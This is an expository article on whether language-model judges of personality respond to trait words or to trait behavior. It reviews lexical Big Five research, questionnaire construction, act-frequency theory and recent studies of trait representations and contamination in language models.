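# Trait words and trait behavior: what language-model judges of personality respond to

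## Trait words, trait behavior and model judges

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and acts, such as being talkative, careful or easily upset. Psychologists mostly measure traits with questionnaires. Researchers now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate traits from text. A model judge is a language model asked to rate or classify the traits shown in a text, such as a person's essay or another model's reply to a user. A trait score is the number or label the judge gives for one trait.

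A text can name a trait ("I am very organized") or contain behavior that fits it, such as a well-ordered list of remaining tasks. A judge that reacts mainly to the naming will give high scores to anyone who uses the right words. This concern has some basis in the history of personality research, because the standard list of traits came from a dictionary.

### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The lexical hypothesis holds that languages develop words, often single words, for the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another. The proposed explanation is that people coin a word for an attribute they find worth noticing and keep it in the language by using it. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg traces the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1884 used a dictionary to estimate how many English words describe character and noticed how much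 their meanings overlap.

Saucier and Goldberg (2001) argue in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* that a researcher can sample a language's single words for personality and defend the sample as representative, because the number of such words is limited. The number of possible questionnaire sentences is practically unlimited, so there is no way to tell whether a given selection is biased. Saucier and Goldberg also caution that personality words describe what people observe on the surface and need not explain it.

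In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 English terms for describing people in an unabridged Webster's dictionary. According to Johnson's *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (2023), they proposed keeping only the words for real and stable tendencies, such as "aggressive" and "sociable", and setting aside temporary states ("frantic"), value judgments ("worthy") and words with only a remote bearing on personality ("lean"). That left about 4,500 words.

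Researchers cut the list down further with factor analysis. The method starts from correlations, which are numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Raters score themselves or people they know on many adjectives, and researchers look for a few underlying dimensions (factors) that would account for the correlations among those ratings. If people rated high on "talkative" also tend to be rated high on "assertive", the two words are grouped under the same factor, even though neither word implies the other. Srivastava's guide for researchers at the University of Oregon gives the "strong, silent type" as an example of someone who is assertive but not talkative.

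In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 terms to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis of a larger set was then too expensive. He reported a dozen factors, which others could not reproduce. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, describe how Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalyzed eight samples in 1961 and found five "relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence".

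Warren Norman went back to the dictionary because the number five might have come from Cattell's choice of variables. He extracted 18,125 terms and kept roughly 2,800 that described stable traits. Goldberg reduced these to 1,710 adjectives, had people rate themselves on them, and found the five factors again. He also found them using 475 common adjectives grouped into 131 clusters of near-synonyms, with almost the same structure in self-ratings and peer ratings. Goldberg had named the factors the Big Five in 1981, using "big" to mean that each is extremely broad.

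The table lists trait words and acts for each of the five factors. The trait words are among those that expert judges picked as most typical of each factor. The acts come from 375 undergraduates who reported how often they did various things. Students who scored higher on a trait reported doing the corresponding act more often.

| Trait | What it covers | Trait words | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Energy, sociability, assertiveness, positive emotion | talkative, assertive, outgoing | Introducing oneself to strangers at a party; taking the lead on a project |
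| Agreeableness | Warmth, trust and modesty, as against antagonism | sympathetic, kind, trusting | Lending things to acquaintances; consoling an upset friend |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control in the service of tasks: planning, organizing, following rules | organized, thorough, reliable | Arriving on time; double-checking a term paper for spelling errors |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, sadness and tension, as against emotional stability | tense, anxious, moody | Getting upset when somebody is angry with one |
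| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of mental life | imaginative, curious, original | Learning something for the pleasure of it; watching documentaries |

The Big Five describes patterns in how people rate people. These patterns are clearest in English and German, and Saucier and Goldberg find no agreed core for the fifth factor across languages. The trait names can also mislead. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, note that people outside psychology often take "openness to experience" to mean openness to company, which is part of extraversion. They therefore renamed the trait "open-mindedness". They also renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality", because "neurotic" still sounds clinical. A prompt that gives a judge only the name of a trait relies on the judge to interpret it as psychologists do.

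### From adjectives to questionnaire items

Oliver John and two colleagues constructed the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) in 1991 from a list of adjectives. Ten judges sorted 300 adjectives from an existing checklist into the five domains or "other". For 112 of the adjectives, at least nine judges chose the same domain. Psychologists had used the same checklist to describe 280 people after observing them over assessment weekends, and in those ratings all but one of the 112 adjectives matched the expected factor.

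The best adjectives then became the cores of short phrases, because people answer a lone adjective less consistently than one with some elaboration. "Original" became "Is original, comes up with new ideas", and "persevering" became "Perseveres until the task is finished". Soto and John describe most of the items as an adjective with a synonym ("Is outgoing, sociable"), a definition ("Is relaxed, handles stress well") or a context ("Is a reliable worker").

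The respondent rates phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who…" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The Conscientiousness score is the mean of nine of these ratings. The scorer first reverses four of them, so agreeing with "Can be somewhat careless" lowers the score.

The questionnaire item "Is a reliable worker" is essentially a trait adjective with a noun attached, and a person who agrees with it is describing their own character. Even "Makes plans and follows through with them", which is about as close to describing behavior as the conscientiousness items get, refers to a habit rather than to what someone did on a particular day. Saucier and Goldberg note that the single word "Courageous" on a rating form stands for the sentence "I am typically courageous". Adjectives, items and self-descriptions are therefore nearly the same material at different lengths.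 Language models could easily have learned the inventories, which are available in print and online.

### Traits as counts of acts

David Buss and Kenneth Craik started from the other end. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, define a disposition by what a person does and how often. On their account "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period of observation Mary performed many arrogant acts, relative to a norm for acts of that kind. The statement summarizes her conduct and does not explain it. ("She issued the command because she is dominant" is, for them, no explanation at all.)

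To decide which acts count as examples of a trait, Buss and Craik asked undergraduates to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down five things those people had done that showed their dominance. They did the same for five other dispositions and, after editing, had 100 acts for each. Panels of 29 to 79 judges then rated how good an example each act was on a seven-point scale. They rated "I forbade her to leave the room" among the most typical dominant acts and "I walked ahead of everybody else" among the least typical.

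Much of this is relevant to judging text. When the students were asked for dominant behavior, many of their answers were trait words, such as "argumentative, talkative, stubborn", rather than acts. Buss and Craik discarded these answers, but people evidently give trait words even when the instructions ask for behavior.

Individual raters also agreed rather little about how typical an act was, so a single human rater is a weak standard for a model judge. The average agreement between two raters ranged from .12 for agreeableness to .44 for quarrelsomeness. The pooled ratings of a whole panel were much more reliable, at .95 or higher for every disposition except agreeableness (.77).

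The counts of acts did not follow the meanings of the words, either. "Dominant" and "submissive" are opposites, and the model of interpersonal traits that Buss and Craik tested predicts a correlation of −1 between them. When 100 students reported which acts they had performed, the correlation was −.13 between dominant and submissive acts, −.13 between gregarious and aloof acts, and −.11 between agreeable and quarrelsome acts.

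The model did put the correlations in roughly the right order. Buss and Craik also allow that some students may have tended to say yes, which would raise all the correlations. Still, the result suggests that a person who does many dominant things may do about as many submissive things as anyone else. A judge who used the meanings of the words to infer one kind of behavior from the other would be wrong.

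### One request, two replies

Suppose that a user sends a chatbot a spreadsheet and asks it to check the figures.

In Reply A, the chatbot calls itself meticulous and dependable but misses the errors. In Reply B, it uses no trait words, but it recomputes the total, finds two duplicate rows, and flags a figure it cannot resolve.

Trait words, such as "meticulous" and "dependable", name dispositions. A trait claim is a statement in which a speaker ascribes a trait to itself, such as "I am meticulous". A trait word can appear without a trait claim, as in "you need a meticulous accountant", which doesn't describe the speaker. Trait behavior, which is plentiful in Reply B, is conduct that a text shows or reports and that fits a trait, whether or not anyone names the trait.

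The distinction has a basis in linguistics. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, places statements about people on a scale from static to dynamic. A personality term ascribes a property, which is more lasting than a state, a process or an action. Reply A uses words for properties, including "dependable", one of the 112 adjectives underlying the BFI-44. Reply B describes actions similar to the term-paper example in the table.

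By Buss and Craik's standard, deciding whether the chatbot is conscientious would take a count of its conscientious acts over many occasions and a norm to compare that count with. Each reply can therefore support a judgment about that reply, but not about whether the chatbot is conscientious.

Words and conduct cannot always be separated. Suppose the user finds the duplicate rows that the chatbot missed in Reply A, and the chatbot answers, "I'm sorry. I told you the sheet was fine, and it wasn't." The reply contains no trait word and makes no trait claim, but writing it is the act of apologizing. An experimenter who deleted these words to see whether the score changed would also delete the behavior.

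Many of the acts in Buss and Craik's lists are done with words, such as telling a joke at a dinner party, complaining about having to do someone a favor, or giving advice that nobody requested. The lists also include continuing to apologize for a minor mistake, which falls in the second most typical quarter of submissive acts. The repetition makes it submissive, since one apology for a real error looks merely considerate. The useful distinction is between naming a disposition and acting on it. In a text, people and models do both with words, so trait behavior cannot be whatever remains once the words that name traits are removed.

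### What a model judge does

The procedure varies in detail, but it usually goes like this:

1. A researcher picks a text and decides what the judge will see with it: the reply alone, or also the user's request and the spreadsheet.
2. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, the trait and a scale. The trait may appear as a bare name, a definition, a list of adjectives or a set of questionnaire items. The scale may be 1 to 5, or just "low" and "high".
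3. The model generates an answer, sometimes with written reasons ahead of the score, and a program extracts the number or label.
4. The researcher repeats this for other texts and traits, and compares the scores with some reference, such as ratings by human observers or the writer's own questionnaire results.

Suppose the judge's prompt defines conscientiousness as being organized, thorough and reliable. Reply A contains near-synonyms of two of those words. Reply B contains none, so the judge has to infer thoroughness from what it says about duplicate rows. A judge that sees only the replies can't know that the chatbot in Reply A missed anything, that the recomputed total in Reply B is correct, or even that the chatbot recomputed it. Giving Reply A a high score on that evidence would be gullible but not absurd, whereas it would clearly be a mistake if the judge could also see the spreadsheet.

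Judging a text is a different task from filling in a questionnaire. A model that marks 5 for "Is a reliable worker" about itself is making a claim about its own traits on a numerical scale. Researchers need a separate argument before applying findings from these self-ratings to models that score somebody else's text. Human ratings are not a pure record of conduct either, since psychologists have long disputed how much they rest on memory of what people did and how much on the meanings of the words.

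Observer agreement is how far two raters, human or model, give the same texts the same scores. For numerical scores, the usual measure is correlation, which does not reflect the overall level of the scores. A judge that scores every text exactly one point too high still correlates perfectly with the reference.

For labels, many studies report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts labeled "high" that really are high) and recall (the share of really high texts that the judge labels "high"). Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

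κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 texts "high" and agree on 82 of the 100. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would also be expected to agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is zero despite 82% agreement.

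## What language models have learned about traits from text

A model judge can score a reply for conscientiousness only if it has learned something in training about what conscientiousness covers. Critics and defenders of model judges agree that models do learn this. Language models group trait adjectives much as people do, assign questionnaire items to the right traits, and predict fairly well which self-descriptions go together in the same person. It is less clear where this knowledge comes from and whether it covers behavior as well as words.

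### Trait adjectives in a model that fills in blanks

The lexical hypothesis holds that the important differences between people end up in the vocabulary. If this is right, a model trained on a lot of English text should contain the trait structure that psychologists get from surveys. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) tested this without collecting ratings from people. Its main model was DeBERTa, which Microsoft had trained to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia, about 11,000 books and a large number of web pages.

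They took 435 adjectives from a 1996 survey by Saucier and Goldberg and placed each one in the sentence "Those close to me say I have a … and … personality". The adjective went after "and", and two blanks went before it. To guess the missing words, DeBERTa computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each blank. These numbers depend on the adjective, since "cruel" keeps different company from "gentle". Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists and used the result as the data for that adjective. (They used two blanks because the model stores many words in two pieces, and a single blank would favor short, common ones.)

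From there the mathematics is the same as for a survey. In the 1996 data each adjective has 899 ratings, from people describing themselves or someone they knew. In the DeBERTa data it has 1,024 numbers. Either way, one can correlate every adjective with every other and look for a few underlying components, using principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Each adjective has a loading on each component, which is a number for how strongly it belongs there. To compare a component from the model with one from the survey, Cutler and Condon computed Tucker's congruence coefficient:

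φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the loading of adjective i on the model's component and yᵢ is its loading on the survey's component. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The three largest components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from the survey. They resemble Agreeableness ("amiable", "generous", "kind"), Extraversion ("excitable" and "impetuous" as against "sedate" and "reserved") and Conscientiousness ("exacting" and "strict" as against "lax"). Cutler and Condon follow a convention that treats two components as identical above 0.95 and fairly similar from 0.85 to 0.94, so only the Agreeableness component counts as fairly similar. Combining eight differently worded sentences raised the figures slightly, to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81.

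The models recovered Neuroticism and Openness poorly. DeBERTa's fourth component mixed the two, with "emotional" and "melancholic" next to "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven of the 435 adjectives belonged mainly to the fifth. None of the 18 models Cutler and Condon tried produced either trait as a separate component. They suspect the problem is with the Big Five rather than the models. The last factors are also weaker in the survey data, and they look more substantial only after a standard statistical step that spreads the variance more evenly.

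DeBERTa usually picked up the sense of a word that applies to people. It placed "cold" near "aloof" and "unfriendly", and "transparent" near "candid" and "frank". The survey respondents did worse on "transparent", which their ratings put closest to "animated", "gossipy" and "meek". But DeBERTa wrongly placed "weariless" near "lethargic".

The correlations between adjectives were much stronger in the model than in the survey, with an average size of 0.248 against 0.086, although three quarters of the 94,395 pairs had the same sign in both. Cutler and Condon treat the survey as a weaker, much noisier version of the same semantic signal, and they think the noise most likely comes from differences between individuals, "that is, personality". Traits seem to go together less consistently in people than in the words that describe them. Buss and Craik's finding that students' dominant and submissive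 acts were almost uncorrelated also suggests this. Cutler and Condon did not study judges, but a judge that relied on these associations would presumably overestimate how strongly traits are correlated in people.

### When all five traits appear

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, found all of the Big Five traits. They gave models such as Llama 3 personal stories, asked for one adjective to describe each story's author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives as the next word. They put these probabilities in a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective, then used singular value decomposition to break the table into components. Five components matched the Big Five one to one and together accounted for 74.3% of the variance.

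However, GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to portray particular levels of the Big Five, so it isn't very surprising that the analysis found five dimensions. The experiment does show that models connect a story about a person with suitable adjectives, which is closer to judging text than anything in the DeBERTa study. A regression on the best model's adjective probabilities correctly identified whether a story was meant to portray a high or low level of a trait 91% of the time, compared with about 70% when GPT-4 scored the stories directly.

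Without stories built around the Big Five, the five traits can again fail to appear. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) computed embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence, for 2,818 trait adjectives. An algorithm then sorted the adjectives into six clusters. The most cohesive cluster contained "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unlikable", which are closer to overall judgments of a person than to traits. When they sorted 300 questionnaire items into five clusters, they found four of the Big Five but not Extraversion.

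The choice of method probably explains part of this. Opposites such as "excitable" and "reserved" can belong to the same component with opposite signs, whereas a cluster has no opposite end. Bouguettaya and Stuart also settled on six clusters by trial and error. Still, the prominence of plain good and bad fits a finding they cite from van der Linden and colleagues, that the largest factor in trait language runs from socially desirable to undesirable. If that factor also shaped a judge's scores, a likable writer would get high marks for every desirable trait.

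Generic embeddings may also be a poor guide to what a full language model has learned. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes a language model that learned to answer questionnaire items as people with given trait levels would. The experimenters then replaced it with a small network that received the same kind of information about trait levels, but only a generic embedding of each item's wording. The small network fitted the 30 items it had trained on, but its error on new items was 1.59, close to the 1.61 expected from pure guessing among five answers. The experiment tested answering questionnaires, not judging text, but it suggests that a language model has learned trait structure that generic sentence similarity does not capture.

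### Questionnaire items

The questionnaires themselves are very probably in language models' training data too. Researchers who give models personality tests worry that the answers may reflect this exposure, which they call data contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 21 models for four questionnaires: the BFI-44, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

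They ran five tests. The table gives the average over all models and questionnaires, the result for GPT-5, and a point of comparison. Errors are in points on the answer scale, and lower is better.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | Average | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item wording | Questionnaire name, item number | The item | 0.31 similarity | 0.56 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
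| Masked keyword | An item with its key word hidden | The exact word | 0.39 correct | 0.79 | No clear baseline |
| Item to trait | The item, the questionnaire name and a list of traits | The trait | 0.94 F1 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Scoring rules | The item, its trait and the answer options | The points for each option | 0.44 error | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
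| Target score | The same, plus a score to aim for | The option that earns it | 0.45 error | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

On average, the models' attempts to recite an item were no closer to it than a generic definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 is the clear exception. Its versions of the BFI-44 items scored 5.74 on a six-point scale of similarity to the originals, while most other models scored around 2 or less. Some models mostly declined to try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of the BFI-44 requests, so we can't infer much from its low score about what it had memorized.

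A model can recall items poorly and still map them to traits almost perfectly, because the mapping prompt contains the whole item. Han and colleagues classify the mapping test as a form of memorization, but a model that had never seen the BFI-44 could read "is talkative" and choose Extraversion from the list of five traits. The BFI-44 also grew out of adjectives that human judges had sorted with little disagreement, so its items should be easy to place for anyone who understands English.

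The recall tests, by contrast, penalize near misses. In an example from Han and colleagues, the word "reserved" is hidden in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". "Quiet" would be a sensible guess and would put the item under the right trait, but it would count as wrong. The item-wording test is even stricter because the prompt supplies only a number, so a model could reproduce all 44 items and still fail by getting them out of order.

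Models also get some keywords right by guessing. A model at the tenth percentile identifies 41% of the hidden words on the PVQ-40, compared with 16% on the BFI-44. The PVQ-40 items are short portraits of a person, which presumably give a model more context to guess from. GPT-5 identifies 84% of the hidden words on the BFI-44, which is harder to explain without memorization.

A model can also match items to the right traits but score them incorrectly. Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0.87 for mapping BFI-44 items to traits, but its error on the scoring rules was 2.25 points, which is worse than guessing. Numbering the options backwards on every item would give an error of 2.4, so Llama may have interpreted the items correctly but reversed the scale.

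These results are a serious problem for questionnaires that a model fills in about itself, because GPT-5 could produce almost any profile on request. They matter less directly for model judges, since none of the five tests involves judging a text. They do make it unlikely that a judge would fail because it could not interpret "Conscientiousness" in a prompt or identify which trait a questionnaire item is about.

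### Which self-descriptions go together

Sorting "is talkative" under Extraversion takes little more than knowing what the words mean. Predicting how people's answers to two items will correlate is harder when the wording doesn't make the relationship clear, as with "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields to predict the correlations for 249 such pairs.

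Both models did better than the vast majority of individuals in either group. But the median of the academics' predictions beat both models on most measures, as did PersonalityMap, a specialized network trained on personality data. The models had evidently learned something about people as well as about words, although they were predicting how people describe themselves on a form.

Attempts to predict answers from wording alone have had mixed results. According to *semanticfa* (2026), Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that the meaning of the items predicted almost nothing about responses to a five-factor inventory, and a reanalysis in 2018 had the same result. Later studies with sentence embeddings recovered the structure of such inventories, in one case by analyzing groups of related items together. Embeddings do better after training on real answers. *Neural network embeddings recover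 value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes a model by Wulff and Mata that was trained on 200,000 pairs of items with known correlations and predicts such correlations reasonably well. Similarity in meaning and similarity in people's answers are therefore related but different, and how much they differ depends a good deal on how one measures meaning.

### Traits acted out

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, came closer to conduct by having a model act the traits out. The model was Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each trait was a scale with two opposite ends, such as joyful–miserable, and the procedure for each scale went like this:

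1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes ten situations in which people at the two ends would behave differently. The situations must not mention either end.
2. Qwen receives a role, for example "You are Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning", and writes what it would do in each situation.
3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each response shows the quality, and the researchers keep only the clear cases. (It agreed with human annotators almost as often as they agreed with one another.)
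4. The researchers take Qwen's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a response, and average them for each end of the scale. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the network that stands for the trait.

This worked for 385 scales. Geng and colleagues then correlated every direction with every other to get a table of which traits Qwen represents as similar. They built a matching table from 77 million ratings of fictional characters, which volunteers had supplied on a website. In that table, two traits are close if the same characters score high on both.

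The correlation between the two tables was 0.77. It fell only to 0.71 when the researchers left out pairs of traits that people treat as near-synonyms, so the match does not depend on pairs such as "kind" and "nice". Agreement was best for scales with obvious behavioral signs, such as empath–psychopath, and close to zero for odd ones such as Coke–Pepsi. The two largest dimensions in Qwen's table were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had found in human impressions in the 1960s.

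The character names are a possible confound. Qwen has presumably read a lot about Petyr Baelish, and so have many of the volunteers who rated him. Part of the agreement could come from shared knowledge of the characters rather than of traits. Geng and colleagues checked this on the 220 scales that produced enough usable responses under three kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt names | Correlation with human impressions |
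|---|---|
| Character and trait | 0.775 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Trait only | 0.635 |

Including names increases the agreement, but most of it remains without them. The prompt behind the 0.635 still includes the trait word, and none of the three prompts leaves out both the name and the trait word. The selection of 220 scales is also somewhat sanitized, because Qwen often declined to act out bad qualities when it had no character to play. On 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, it produced too few usable responses for the harmful end.

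Unlike the work on adjectives, this work derives its directions from passages in which somebody does or says something, so the directions could in principle capture how conduct relates to traits. But Qwen wrote most of these passages with a trait word in its prompt, so its activations may reflect the word as well as the conduct. The character-only result eases this concern, because the prompt there contained no trait word.

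A bigger limitation is that Qwen is compared with volunteers' ratings. These are very reproducible, since tables built from two random halves of the rating sessions correlate at 0.998, but Geng and colleagues note that they record shared impressions rather than the characters' "true" dispositions. The scales also treat traits such as joyful and miserable as opposites, so a volunteer cannot report that a character is often both. Ratings like these therefore could not reveal the pattern that Buss and Craik found in people's acts. High agreement between Qwen and the volunteers means that Qwen reproduces people's ideas about which traits go together, including any mistaken ones.

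Geng and colleagues also collected real quoted lines from 256 characters whose names had not appeared in the prompts, ran the lines through Qwen, and compared the activations with the trait directions. The quotations contained almost no trait words, but the resulting profiles still agreed with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 scales and 0.40 over the 195 scales on which the two tables had matched best. About 95% of the characters had a positive correlation over all 385 scales.

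This is fairly good evidence that Qwen's trait representations respond to more than trait vocabulary, although it comes from the network's internals and not from a judge's scores. Some of the results were wrong. The activations classed Aladdin's clever talk as studious and disciplined, while people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. They classed Little John's blunt lines as cold, while people see him as a warm companion. The activations followed how a character talks, but the volunteers had also seen what the character does.

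### Popular psychology

Training data presumably also includes a lot of popular psychology, such as magazine quizzes, descriptions of personality types and lists of things that introverts do. Models could learn from these texts how traits relate to habits, because they often describe what a given type of person does at a party or on a free weekend. Nobody seems to have measured how much such texts contribute to what models learn about traits.

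In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), researchers removed some of a model's connections to bring out different types from the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. When asked for its type, one version answered that it was an INFP, that INFPs are "often described as dreamers", and that they take time to trust others. The model can evidently reproduce the stock language of type descriptions when a question calls for it, but that does not mean it would use this language to judge someone's writing.

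Research on training data has focused on other questions. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) examines the style of specialized collections of text, such as how often they use commands or how varied their vocabulary is. One of its hypotheses is that a model trained on many commands will write assertively, and that personality classifiers will label this as extraversion. That would help explain which traits a model displays, but not what it has learned about them.

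Among Cutler and Condon's 18 models, one trained on 850 million tweets recovered the first three factors moderately well, and one trained on health records did badly. This is an indirect hint that everyday talk about people may be enough to teach a model the basic structure of traits. But tweets also contain plenty of popular psychology, and the models differed in other ways.

A better test would focus on cases where popular usage and research disagree, such as laypeople taking openness to mean sociability. A judge that gave high Openness scores to sociable but unimaginative replies would probably have learned the word from popular usage.

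### From words to acts

Most of this evidence concerns language that describes people. A model can place "thorough" next to "organized", sort "Is a reliable worker" under Conscientiousness and predict which other items a reliable worker will endorse, without being able to tell that recomputing a total is a thorough thing to do. Cutler and Condon say explicitly that their data reflect "semantic structure rather than judgments of behavior". That suits their purpose, because the lexical hypothesis is about the structure of the vocabulary. But anyone who wants to use a model as a judge still needs to know whether it can recognize traits in behavior.

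Human annotators could usually recognize the trait that Qwen was portraying in the acted-out scenarios, which suggests that models know at least something about which acts express a trait. But producing a cunning act on request is easier than noticing one, because the request names the trait to portray.

A more direct test would use Buss and Craik's method, asking models how typical each act in a list is of a trait and comparing their answers with a human panel's ratings. But the list would already describe each act in a short sentence, whereas a judge has to find the acts in a reply that may be long and mostly about something else. In Reply B, for example, the chatbot only mentions two duplicate rows, and the judge has to infer that finding them took care.

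## The view that judges respond to trait vocabulary

A critic of model judges can turn what models know about traits into an argument against them. According to this vocabulary view, a judge gives high scores to text that resembles a description of the trait, whether or not the text shows the trait. The argument has four premises:

1. Models learn about traits mainly from descriptions of people, such as adjective lists, questionnaire items and profiles of personality types.
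2. These descriptions are dense in trait words.
3. When a prompt asks about a trait, the judge gives higher scores to text that resembles such descriptions.
4. Text that names a trait resembles them more closely than text that shows it.

On this view, text that names a trait will tend to score higher than text that shows it. Reply A, which uses the words "meticulous" and "dependable", would score higher than Reply B on conscientiousness, perhaps even if the judge were given the spreadsheet.

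The strong version of this view is that judges respond only to trait vocabulary, and the weaker version is that trait words add to a score that also depends on behavior. The weaker version is easier to believe, and it would still be a problem for anyone comparing chatbots that differ in how much they talk about themselves.

### Which premises have evidence

The claim that descriptions contain many trait words has good support, at least for questionnaires. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a sentence encoder, which turns text into embeddings, to compare each BFI-44 item with one-sentence definitions of the five traits. For 77% of the items, the closest definition was the one for the trait the item is meant to measure, compared with 20% for guessing.

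The overlap in wording explains why. Their definition of Agreeableness includes "cooperative, trusting, and helpful toward others", and the BFI-44 contains the items "is generally trusting", "likes to cooperate with others" and "is helpful and unselfish with others". Song and colleagues call this property textual transparency, meaning how easily one can tell from an item's wording which construct (trait or value) it is meant to measure.

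It is unclear how much of a model's knowledge of traits comes from descriptions of them. The questionnaires are very probably in the training data, but so are novels, news reports and forum arguments, in which people display traits that nobody names.

No direct evidence shows that judges reward text for resembling a description, and if they did, the effect would depend on the description. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) gave its judge criteria for each trait and score level, describing how people with high and low levels behave. A judge that rewarded resemblance to criteria like these would favor text about behavior. The argument that judges respond to trait vocabulary is strongest when the prompt contains only a trait name or a list of adjectives.

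We can test the conclusion without settling any of the premises. *LEX-EC* (2026) masks some of the words in a text, and a change like this lets us see whether the scores change too. Song and colleagues' study takes a different approach, but it is the most detailed evidence on how models respond to the wording of trait descriptions.

### How Value Portrait links replies to traits

Song and colleagues wanted to know whether questionnaires reveal how language models respond to ordinary users. For this they needed realistic replies with known links to traits, which they took from an existing dataset. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, describe how they built it:

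1. They selected 104 queries, a quarter each from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby.
2. GPT-4o wrote five short replies to each query, with instructions to make them distinct, realistic and polarizing. This produced 520 pairs of a query and a reply.
3. They recruited 681 people online and asked them, "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" Each pair received about 46 ratings on a six-point scale.
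4. The same people filled in two short questionnaires, the BFI-10 for the Big Five and the PVQ-21 for ten basic values, such as Power, Benevolence and Tradition.
5. For each pair, Han, Choi and colleagues correlated the similarity ratings with the raters' scores on each trait and value.

Song and colleagues then tagged each pair with every trait or value that had a correlation of at least 0.30. This produced 228 trait tags and 286 value tags. A reply tagged with Agreeableness is therefore one that agreeable people tended to find close to their own thinking.

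The method comes from questionnaire development, where researchers check a new item by correlating people's answers to it with their scores on an established test. Han, Choi and colleagues chose it because they distrust labels from annotators, who may rely on stereotypes. But the tags need not correspond to anything visible in the reply.

One reply to a query about which physical features people find attractive in women is that some people value tall women who "command presence and elegance", while others prefer compactness. The reply's correlation with Agreeableness is 0.34, so it gets the tag.

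Another reply advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Its correlation with Agreeableness is −0.43, though most readers would probably call the advice warm. Its correlation with Neuroticism is 0.34, which is high enough for a Neuroticism tag.

Some of the tags must also be flukes. When the true correlation is zero, a sample of 46 people will produce a correlation of 0.30 or more about 2% of the time. Pairing 520 pairs with 15 traits and values gives 7,800 correlations, so chance alone would yield around 170 tags, compared with the 514 in the dataset. The trait scores are also rough, because the BFI-10 has only two items per trait.

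Song and colleagues tested whether the tags generalize to new raters by deriving them from four fifths of the raters and checking them on the rest. The held-out raters preferred replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profiles. For traits, however, the correlation was 0.03 after adjusting for differences between replies and between raters, which is statistically detectable (p = 0.001) but tiny.

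### Consistent answers, inconsistent replies

Song and colleagues gave the BFI-44 and three other questionnaires to eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. To see whether a model's answers form a consistent profile, they computed eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in item scores that lies between traits:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ is the model's score on item i, m is the mean over all items, mₖ is the mean over the items for trait k, and nₖ is the number of those items. If a model gave the same score to all the items for a given trait, and different scores to different traits, η² would be 1. If the trait labels were assigned at random, η² would average (K − 1)/(N − 1) for K traits and N items, which is 4/43, or 0.093, for the BFI-44.

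The average for the eight models was 0.492. Other researchers have taken consistency of this kind as a sign that models have stable dispositions.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the Value Portrait replies. They computed the probability that a model would generate each reply to its query, rather than asking the model to rate the reply. If a model had a stable agreeable tendency, replies with the Agreeableness tag should get similar probabilities across queries. But on average, η² was no higher than random labels would give.

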